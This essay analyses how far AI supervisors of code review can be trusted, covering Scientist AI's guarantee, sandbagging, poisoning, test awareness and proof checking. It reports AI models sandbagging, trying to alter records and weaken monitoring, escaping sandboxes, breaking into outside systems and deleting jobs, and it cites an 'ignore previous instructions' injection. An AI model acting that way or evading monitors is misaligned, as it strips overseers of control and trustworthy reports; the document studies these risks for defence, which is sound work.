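Suppose the probability of harm is 0.02 if a change merges and 0.001 if it doesn't. The log-odds are about −3.9 and −6.9, so the excess is about 3.0, and a threshold of α = 2 blocks the change. If the risk without the merge is 0.001, this threshold allows the merge only if the risk with it is below roughly 0.0073.

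Because the rule measures relative risk, it can give strange results. If the probability of harm is already 20%, an output that raises it to 60% has an excess of 1.8, so the rule allows it when α = 2. An output that raises the probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred million has an excess of 2.3, so the rule blocks it. Bengio and colleagues clip extreme probabilities to keep the log-odds finite, and a high enough floor would fix the second case, but not the first. A company would probably want a limit on absolute risk too.

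Ignorance makes the rule cautious only in some cases. If half the weight is on models that give a 4% probability of harm from merging, and half on models that give 0.1%, the average is about 2% and the rule still blocks the change. But a predictor that had learned nothing about backdoors might give the same probability of harm whether or not the change merged. The excess would then be zero, and the scaffold would approve every change.

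Withholding a change also has to be safer than releasing it, which it might not be if the change is an urgent security fix. Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose a backdoor has four parts, each with an excess of 1.0. All four pass, but if the increases add, the risk goes from 0.1% to about 5%. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit, A_safe, on the total increase over a whole deployment. They acknowledge that the rule for single outputs doesn't guarantee that the total stays within this limit, and suggest a risk budget that each release would draw on.

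### A bound on dangerous predictors

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so it fails if the predictor systematically understates them. The central theorem concerns how likely training is to produce such a predictor. Training is partly random because it starts from random settings and uses the data in a random order. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would increase the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with always withholding. This increase is calculated using the honest posterior, so a predictor's own low estimates of harm cannot make it count as safe.

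The argument sorts predictors into bands by their loss, so that it compares predictors of roughly equal overall accuracy. Two quantities then matter:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the settings are still random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any point during training.

The theorem is

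P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The bound holds because training can raise the dangerous share within each band to at most C_bad × R_shell, and the average over the bands can't be higher than that. For example, if one predictor in a hypothetical billion is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1 and therefore uninformative.

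The theorem is therefore reassuring only to the extent that we have reason to think the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues say nobody can compute either one directly in practice. They propose trying to refute the claim that R_shell is low by training or initialising many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would count against the claim, but finding none wouldn't establish it.

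### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms its users. To allow this, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users, always in the dangerous direction. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

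This number is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network's errors are often far from independent. A guardrail that had learned to treat a gentle tone as a sign of safety could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. The paper's appendix allows for a similar problem, in which the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary a lot with little change in their loss.

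The argument is weaker still for code review. On the same rough calculation, one predictor in 100 million would wrongly approve all four parts of a four-part backdoor, but one in 100 would wrongly approve a backdoor contained in a single change. Bengio and colleagues limit their claim to harms that need many coordinated errors or very large errors, so an ordinary backdoor may fall outside it.

The coordination can also come from the agent being supervised. A coding agent that keeps retrying blocked changes only needs to find the predictor's accidental errors. This is probably the most serious gap between the theorem and the job of supervising an agent. The theorem addresses whether the supervisor will turn against its operators, but the company also needs the supervisor to withstand others' attempts to fool it.

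### Whether training favours them

The case for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. If training did favour them, it would have to be by accident, through something the training process can detect, such as the size of the corrections it makes to the network. The appendix gives a more detailed bound on the dangerous share within a band, which in slightly simplified notation is

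share ≤ exp(K + M + log N − dΨ).

Here K measures how much the features visible to training happen to reveal about which predictors are dangerous, M measures any head start from the random starting settings, and N is the number of error patterns that would produce the harm. The last term is the rarity of those patterns, where d is roughly the number of possible questions and Ψ is the rate at which rarity grows with d. Bengio and colleagues expect K and log N to depend on the number of coordinated errors, which is tiny compared with d. But if a few errors are enough to cause the harm, Ψ can be close to zero, and then a huge d does not help much.

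A billionfold increase is not obviously absurd. Far fewer than one random network in a billion can write a grammatical paragraph, yet training reliably produces one that can. Sorting predictors by loss removes the part of this effect that comes from accuracy. But two networks with the same loss may work very differently inside, and training may be much more likely to produce one kind than the other. If planning towards goals is an easy way for a network to become accurate, training could make planners more likely even without any signal about consequences.

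The symmetry condition only partly protects against that. Training that treats mirror-image predictors alike cannot make a predictor that steers the counter to 10 more likely than one that steers it to −10, but it could still make both more likely than one that doesn't steer at all. The risk of most specific harms would be small, because it would be divided among many possible goals. Avoiding human oversight is an exception, because a system with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to do it.

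A simpler result doesn't depend on C_bad, which some readers may find unconvincing. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the honest posterior, so its guarded deployment becomes as safe as the posterior's. This result assumes that the posterior's own deployment would stay within A_safe. It also doesn't specify how much computing power is enough, which a company would need to know before switching the supervisor on.

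### Hidden goals and unexpressed beliefs

One objection is that a network can acquire goals that its training never rewarded, so a system trained only to predict might contain an internal process that predicts well as a means to some other goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would still have to act through the predictor's answers. At zero loss, every answer matches the posterior. Above zero, the process would have to consistently understate risks, which the bound is meant to make improbable. Training must also give substantial weight to questions about harm, so that it penalizes lies on those questions. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

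The penalty may have little effect here, because lying about four questions while answering a million honestly would hardly change a predictor's average loss. So the reply depends mostly on dangerous predictors being rare, and the doubts about R_shell and C_bad apply fully to it.

A related objection is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has learned. Suppose the network's internal calculations separate backdoored code from clean code, but its answers match what a typical human reviewer would conclude. An honest system and one that imitates reviewers give the same answer whenever the reviewers are right. When reviewers miss a backdoor, the two systems' answers differ, but checks against human judgments cannot show which one is honest.

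Scientist AI would help by treating "is this code safe?" and "would a reviewer call this code safe?" as different questions. The Explainer also has to state its intermediate reasoning, and the predictor's probabilities for those statements have to be consistent. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support the answer would create an inconsistency, which training penalises. Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a network may contain information that never appears in its statements. They argue that the safety theorem doesn't need a full solution, since a concealed belief becomes dangerous only through coordinated errors. In code review, though, a single piece of unreported information could let a backdoor through.

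### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can affect the event it predicts. Suppose a company asks whether the volunteers maintaining a piece of free software will abandon it within a year. If the published forecast is below 50%, most of them stay and the real chance of abandonment is 10%. If it is 50% or higher, they start leaving and the real chance is 90%. Either 10% or 90% would be an accurate forecast, so choosing between them means choosing what is likely to happen to the software. A system that made this choice inside its network would be influencing events even though its forecasts were perfectly accurate.

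The design moves the choice out of the predictor. The predictor learns to answer conditional questions, such as how likely the volunteers are to leave if the system announces 10%. The scaffold then looks for a forecast q that remains correct once announced:

q = P(event | the system announces q).

If several values work, the scaffold chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. If none works, it can take the value with the smallest mismatch. Bengio and colleagues also require that the effects of an announcement produce no training signal.

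This is a reasonable answer, although it mostly moves the agency to whoever writes the scaffold's criteria. That person decides which future to favour, but others can at least read the decision in the code. A code reviewer could avoid most of the difficulty by reporting only how risky a change would be if merged, because warning the engineers doesn't change that risk.

### What the argument leaves open

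Bengio and colleagues are fairly explicit about the limits of their argument. Several of them matter directly for supervision:

- Honest error. The predictor may miss a backdoor because it lacks data or computing power. The theorem covers hidden goals, so these mistakes are outside it.
- Unrecognised hazards. The theorem judges danger by the posterior, and the posterior can be wrong. If the dataset says too little about a new kind of attack, even a perfect approximation may approve it.
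- The definition of harm. People have to specify H, and the paper doesn't settle how.
- Adversarial inputs. An instruction hidden in a code comment, such as "ignore previous instructions", would enter the system as something that somebody wrote, which should make the predictor less likely to obey it. Bengio and colleagues expect some robustness from this but leave the analysis to future work. It wouldn't stop an attack on the software that converts the text.
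- Misuse and tampering. A person could use an honest predictor to plan a crime, or choose the training data so that even honest answers lead to harm.
- Agents built on the predictor. A program could repeatedly ask what a skilled attacker would do next and then carry out the answer. The combined system would be an agent even though the predictor is not.
- Several predictors interacting. The theorem covers one predictor, and its guarantee may not carry over to a group.

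Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold search databases or run code so that the supervisor can investigate. The results would have to pass through the same conversion as other text, and training could never reward a search for its effects on the world. A code reviewer could then test a suspicious change without the predictor acquiring a goal. But there is not yet a safety argument for the whole arrangement, which is what a company would deploy.

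### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a public statement about the formal paper, expresses more confidence about supervision than the paper does. In it, Iulian Serban, LawZero's research director and a co-author of the paper, calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". According to the same statement, however, the argument does not cover honest mistakes, misuse or larger agentic systems, and research on agentic extensions is under way.

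By late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed a single experimental paper, which tested existing language models rather than Scientist AI. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families while the models read a particular sentence, and the models could often identify that sentence with perfect accuracy. The researchers suggest that models might use such signals to tell when they are in training, which would make their behaviour there a less reliable guide to their behaviour elsewhere. The page is incomplete, since it leaves out the formal paper, but it contains no results from a trained Scientist AI. Without such results, Scientist AI's miss rate and false alarm rate can't be compared with those of existing supervisors.

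LawZero's resources have grown quickly. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero intends to use to train and evaluate core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). Canada and Germany then committed up to C$300 million in September (LawZero, 2026). Soltys (2026) reports that the money will also pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership.

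LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, with guardrails as the first use, according to Be Giant. How it trains them will matter as much as how many attacks they catch, because the formal argument would not cover a guardrail built from an existing language model. Such a model would already have learned from human text in the way the design is meant to avoid. If LawZero starts from one to save time and money, the guardrail may still be a good supervisor, but without the support of that argument.

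## Trusting a model because it is too weak to deceive

A company with 30,000 code changes to review today can't wait for LawZero's first product. The models it can buy now are mostly chat models, which may have picked up goals in training. Under premise 2, the company can still trust a model that is too weak to plan a deception and keep it up, without first showing that the model's aims are good. This is attractive because nobody can reliably determine a model's aims, whereas tests can in principle measure its abilities.

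Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* (2023) that confidence in a model falls as it becomes more capable.

Developers already reason this way about their own products. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) claims that Claude Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely to be capable of hiding" dangerous goals from the company's tests, and this is one of the report's main claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case on misalignment with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the abilities a model would need to undermine oversight on purpose. Both reports are mainly about models that work as agents. With some changes, the same argument can support using a model as a supervisor.

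### What a deceptive reviewer would need

To deliberately let a backdoor into a company's code without being caught, a reviewing model would have to recognize that it is a reviewer, that engineers check some of its verdicts, and that the change in front of it is real and not a test. It would have to plan without writing the plan down, because the engineers can read its reasoning. It would also have to be consistent enough to never give itself away across thousands of reviews.

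A weak model that tries to deceive should fail first at staying consistent. If a deceptive reviewer gives itself away in 2% of the cases where it lies, and has to lie 100 times, the chance that it never slips is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If it has to lie only once, the chance is 98%. Weakness is therefore much better protection against a long series of lies than against one bad approval.

Lying is also easy for a reviewer. A coding agent has to write a backdoor that works and looks innocent, but a reviewer only has to answer "safe". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges that subtle deliberate underperformance may not require much step-by-step reasoning. So evidence that a model can't carry out complicated sabotage is less reassuring when the model only has to answer yes or no.

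A weak reviewer might still be unable to tell real changes from tests, which is very useful. Suppose the company mixes 300 planted backdoors into its ordinary changes and the reviewer blocks all 300. By a standard rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of trials), the company can be 95% confident that the reviewer's miss rate on such changes is below 1%. Normally this would be evidence only of competence. But a reviewer that can't tell planted backdoors from real ones has to treat them alike, so the 1% limit covers deliberate misses as well as accidental ones.

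This only works for backdoors that resemble the planted ones. It also depends entirely on the reviewer's ignorance, so the company needs evidence of that too.

### Testing for abilities that should be missing

Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview is a fairly detailed example of how a developer can test for these abilities.

Researchers measure unspoken planning by asking a model to solve mathematics problems without writing any working, and they rate each problem by how long it takes a skilled person. Anthropic estimates that Opus 4.6 solves half of the problems that take a person about 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes when the prompt repeats the problem five times. A model with that limit could probably form a simple intention silently but would struggle to work out a four-part backdoor.

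A model could also hide its planning inside reasoning that looks ordinary, for example by using particular phrasings as a private code. To test this, Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's written reasoning with a paraphrase and found that its mathematics scores did not fall. A private code should not survive paraphrasing, so the model was probably not using one, at least in mathematics. Anthropic concludes that if the written reasoning never mentions a topic, the model probably isn't reasoning about it at length. However, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward calculation in 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. This may have partly trained the model to make its reasoning look good, and Anthropic doesn't know how large the effect was.

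In SHADE-Arena, a model receives an ordinary task and a secret side task, and succeeds only if it finishes both without a monitor noticing. When the models wrote long reasoning, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. In a simpler test of secrecy, the model has to protect a password while another AI tries to extract it over a long conversation. None of the recent Claude models could do this reliably.

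The most relevant test for a reviewer is whether it can take an action only rarely. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 cases has a 61% chance of getting through a 500-case audit without misbehaving. If it then reviewed 30,000 changes a day at a company, it would misbehave about 30 times a day. Anthropic therefore asked its models to take a harmless action at a specified low rate. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did so when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness and a method for using it. In more realistic settings without that help, the rate fell to zero for every model tested. The models could also reason openly about the decision, which a deceptive model would have to avoid.

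Anthropic calls all this "moderately strong evidence" that Mythos Preview couldn't perform complex covert tasks reliably. That seems about right for a model working as an agent. For a model working as a reviewer, I would rely mostly on the rare-action result, which is valid only if the model tried to do well on the test.

### Weakness that a model could fake

A low score is the reassuring result in all of these tests, but a model can score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI tested ten ways of detecting it in an auditing game. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Methods that looked only at the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model.

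Further training worked better. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This matters less to a company choosing a supervisor, because it mainly wants to know what the model can do at its best and can train the model before measuring that.

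This is hard to do for secrecy. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on the secrecy tests, because rewarding a model for getting past a monitor would teach it that skill and make its score unrealistically high. Anthropic's argument that the model wasn't sandbagging rests mostly on the plausible rise in scores from one model to the next, and on the claim that Mythos Preview probably couldn't fake a score that fits this trend without some sign of it in its reasoning. But Opus 4.6, the older model, did better than Mythos Preview on the password and rare-action tests, which Anthropic finds surprising. And in one transcript, Mythos Preview had several suspiciously good solutions to a research task and submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

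The models being tested may also have influenced the tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, developers used both Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the models' own evaluation infrastructure.

Still, sandbagging well is a sophisticated deception, because the model has to recognise the test, guess which score will look natural, and get that score without writing down why. A model far too weak to deceive can't do this, so the problem is worst for models near the threshold. A company would most like to use these models because they are the best reviewers among the candidates.

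### Flaws that require no cunning

The incapacity argument doesn't cover deception planned by someone else. If an attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data, a reviewer might learn to approve any change that contains a certain odd phrase. It wouldn't need to understand its situation, keep a secret or decide when to act, because the attacker would supply the phrase when needed. The 300 planted backdoors wouldn't reveal the problem unless one of them contained the phrase.

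Anthropic says it can't definitively rule out data poisoning, and one of its exercises shows that a planted flaw can be hard to find. Researchers trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's pre-release audit missed this behaviour, although audits had caught the deliberately misaligned models in the company's earlier exercises. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's actual behaviour did catch the bugs, but this is only partly reassuring when the model is a supervisor, because a bad approval leaves much less evidence than a bug does.

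A reviewer could also inherit a flaw from the model that helped train it. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is a cheap way to get a decent reviewer. In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues tested whether traits can pass between models through data unrelated to those traits. They told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

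In the worrying version of the experiment, earlier training had made the teacher broadly malicious. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the student's training data, but the student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open-ended questions, and some of those answers recommended violence. Comparison models gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. Reading the training data would not have revealed the problem, since it contained only numbers.

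The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically, at least for an idealised case. If both models start from the same network, a small step towards imitating the teacher on any data can't move the student away from the teacher's traits, but this guarantee doesn't hold when the starting networks differ.

In follow-up work, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced the transfer to a small number of places in the data where teachers with different traits would have chosen different words, and found that just paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. But Draganov and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, built a poisoning attack on a similar principle that worked across different models. Defenders could not filter it out even when they knew how it worked.

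The code-review company should check where its reviewer came from. A small model that learned from the coding agent's outputs is a poor choice, however weak it is. An older model can't have learned from a newer one, but it might still share a flaw that the newer model picked up from it. Mythos Preview's early training, for example, used reasoning transcripts from previous Claude models. Whether flaws spread this way in practice is unknown, and the owl experiments don't settle it because they relied on the teacher and student having the same starting network.

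### Models that notice the test

Tests of trust are also getting weaker because models increasingly recognise them. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of episodes whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

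The 96% figure comes from tests alone, so it doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real work. If the model also suspected a test in 90% of real work, its suspicion would be only 1.07 times as common in tests, and it would learn almost nothing from it. If it suspected a test in just 10% of real work, its suspicion would be 9.6 times as common in tests, and it could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. A deceptive reviewer that always suspected a test would have a reason to behave well all the time, but no company should depend on that.

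It matters more whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes what it does. Anthropic looked for this inside Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that test awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the company's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so it is hard to say how far to discount the audit.

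Anthropic made a more direct attempt with Mythos Preview, suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising a test and repeating its behavioural audits. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. The company puts more weight on evidence from ordinary internal use, where there is no test to recognise. That evidence is useful, but everyday work contains few of the strange situations in which a deceptive model would be most likely to act.

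Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that test awareness will become harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models should be better at concealing it. In its tests of Argon, Apollo found much less misbehaviour than in earlier models, but had less confidence in this finding because Argon mentioned being tested much more often. Argon also scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of sabotage ability and beat the human baselines, so those tests can no longer put an upper limit on what it can do. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews and similarly concludes that the current foundations of oversight in general will probably erode unless somebody intervenes.

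### Which models the developers use

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual setup inside AI companies, in which separate models act as monitors and people examine what they flag. Companies choose different models for this role.

Anthropic has mostly used models at least a step behind its best. The August row in the table comes from a security blogger's reading of the company's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The OpenAI row comes from Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*.

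| Developer and date | Most capable model watched | Monitor | Monitor compared with that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5, with Sonnet 4.5 filtering its flags | One version older |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Older and much less capable |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | Less capable |
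| OpenAI, June 2026 | Internal coding agents | A frontier reasoning model | Roughly the same class |

The comparison is with the strongest model in use. Employees also use other models, so Opus 4.6 was presumably sometimes reading transcripts of Opus 4.6.

In February, Anthropic said it trusted the Claude models that ran and scored its audits mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their outputs. It added that Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected in real use. This trust is based on a track record rather than on the models being too weak to deceive, and a patient deceptive model could build up such a record. The two kinds of evidence are stronger together, because a model that is bad at keeping secrets is unlikely to have kept one through months of heavy use.

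Premise 2 gives little support to OpenAI's choice, because a frontier reasoning model is roughly as able to deceive as the agents it watches. OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic and delivers its review about 30 minutes later. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra agents tried to alter records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents were open about this in their reasoning in those cases, but a company would still want strong evidence that a model like that can be trusted before using it as a monitor.

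It is harder to tell which model Google DeepMind uses as a monitor. Help Net Security describes an analysis by researchers at Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI that drew on public disclosures from all three companies, but the article gives details of monitoring only for Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepMind has acknowledged that Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, but that does not show which model does the monitoring.

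Developers also use their models to investigate incidents. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious, though this result is only as trustworthy as the Claude model that did the review.

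### Whether any current model is both weak enough and good enough

Premises 2 and 3 are in tension, because a model too weak to deceive may also be too weak to review code well. Spotting a disguised backdoor partly requires imagining how someone would build one, and a model that can imagine this well is closer to being able to build one itself. How well weaker models detect problems in stronger models' work is an empirical question.

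The newest models are poor candidates for this kind of trust. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before got past about 6 minutes. Anthropic's figure of roughly 3 minutes for Opus 4.6 isn't exactly comparable, because it is based on different problems and human comparisons, but the jump is far too large for those differences to explain. The result removes one of the main reasons for thinking that a model can't plan without writing its reasoning down.

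AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested lacked its usual safeguards and refused to try in 64% of episodes, so undetected escapes made up at most about 16% of all episodes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Recent models also still struggle to keep a forbidden topic out of their reasoning when that reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. Even these models therefore have limits, but those limits help least when deception is short and simple, as a reviewer's would be.

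Models from early 2026 look like better candidates. Opus 4.6 could plan very little in silence, couldn't protect a password and couldn't act at a low random rate without help. It is also capable enough that Anthropic still used it as a monitor in August. If any current model is both too weak to deceive and strong enough to monitor, it is probably one like this, and it seems reasonable to trust it for narrow questions. The evidence that it can't deceive is fairly good, but the evidence that nobody has poisoned it, or that it has inherited nothing from its predecessors, is weaker.

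An old model's abilities stay fixed while the agents it reviews improve, so the evidence about those abilities doesn't go out of date by itself. But the company can accidentally invalidate that evidence by adding to what the reviewer can do. A memory file would give it some of the consistency across cases that it lacked, and a random number generator would help it take an action only rarely. The company would then have to rerun the tests on the model with these additions. A more serious problem is that the reviewer falls further behind the agents with every release, and any replacement will be a newer model that is less clearly too weak to deceive.

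### Asking outsiders to check

Developers currently choose their own monitors and also judge whether those monitors deserve trust. In November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn described Apollo Research's alternative, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer and test six claims about its monitoring. The approach comes from *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), which proposes that outsiders try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish their findings.

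The first of the six claims is that monitors run everywhere the developer uses its models internally. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* suggests that this claim is worth checking. Anthropic's monitor read 25% of the consequential actions taken through common coding tools but only 0.2% of most other traffic involving tools, and the incidents behind the company's higher risk rating all occurred in the 0.2% category. In a separate case, an unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone.

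The second claim is about the monitors' capability, and the third is about whether they are trusted. It makes sense to separate these because a developer can improve its score on one while making the other worse. Replacing Opus 4.6 with the newest model would probably raise the detection rate, but there is a fairly good argument that Opus 4.6 is too weak to deceive and hardly any for the newest model. The proposal covers whether anyone would notice an agent subverting its monitor and whether the developer would disclose the incident properly. It deliberately leaves out sandboxes and other ways of limiting the damage.

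Outsiders can use logs to check a monitor's coverage and planted cases to check its capability. Its trustworthiness is harder to assess, and an evaluator would need unusual access to learn much about it. The evaluator would need to be able to train the monitor to test properly for sandbagging, and to know which models produced its training data to look for inherited flaws. Developers closely guard both that access and that information. Apollo offers its own monitoring product, so it has some commercial interest in how the industry sets these standards.

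*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a first trial, now under way, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, with the right to explain publicly what limits they worked under. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert oversight, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. The trustworthiness of the monitors is not listed as a separate question, but OpenAI's monitor is also a frontier model, so anything the team learns about how OpenAI's frontier models behave should apply to it.

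## Whether a weaker supervisor can judge stronger work

An older model such as Opus 4.6 may be too weak to deceive a company, but the company also needs it to judge changes that a newer, more capable agent wrote. The usual argument that it can do this is that checking work is easier than producing it, which is clearly true of some tasks but doubtful for others.

Factoring a number is the classic case where a weaker supervisor can judge stronger work. Finding the factors of 54,173,879 by trying the primes in order takes nearly 900 divisions, but confirming the answer, 6,841 × 7,919, takes one multiplication. A person who could never have found the factors can still check them, however clever the finder was.

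Finding a backdoor in code is often harder than planting one, because the attacker needs only one flaw that nobody notices, while the reviewer has to rule out flaws everywhere in the change, for every input the code might receive. A code change doesn't come with anything that can be checked almost at once, as the two factors in a factorization can. A weak supervisor does much better if the agent has to supply evidence that is easy to check, ideally a formal proof.

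### Checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that software can check every step. The next day, the communities around Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof as correct in a joint statement on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

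Nobody could have read 17 million lines in a day, and the software that checked them does not understand number theory. Lean's kernel, a small program at the centre of the system, applies a fixed set of rules for deriving one statement from another. If a proof contains the lines "every prime above 2 is odd" and "7,919 is a prime above 2", one of the rules permits the line "7,919 is odd". The kernel only compares patterns, so replacing "prime" and "odd" with other words throughout would not change the result. If no rule permits a line, the kernel rejects the proof.

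This is why the gap in ability between author and checker doesn't matter here. A stronger model can prove more theorems, but it can't get a false one through by being subtle or persuasive, because the kernel has no judgment to influence. Checking is also fast. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks on all 175,187 files, and one independently written checker checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. The list also confirms that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the crudest way of cheating, adding the conclusion as an assumption.

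The weak point is the checker, since programs have bugs and strong models are good at finding them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bug discoveries in 2026, affecting Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people began to wonder whether an agent that had to produce a difficult proof might look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

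Lean's developers responded partly by encouraging more checkers, and a public comparison site now lists 36. A bug in one will hopefully not be in the rest. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof as long as the usual set theory is consistent. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed con-leche, a second checker with the same kind of guarantee, and several others. These checks ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. In this one area, the regress of supervisors seems to stop at foundations that mathematicians already accept.

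### Whether the statement is the one people wanted

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. It defines a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

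That mistake would come to light, because nobody could prove the theorem. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can still be proved. Suppose the company asks for a sorting function, along with a proof that the output is always in order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because the company forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A proof checker would not detect the omission.

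With the Riemann hypothesis, people had dealt with this problem in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Lean's library, and experts had vetted it. After Alpöge's release, the community put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that the new proof proved exactly that statement. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 files only support it. People therefore had to judge only a very short text, and software could check the rest.

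The division of labour is not always this favourable. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom Math recently announced a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions carefully, and thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem.

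People can also misread what a successful check covers. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of these doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who heard that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

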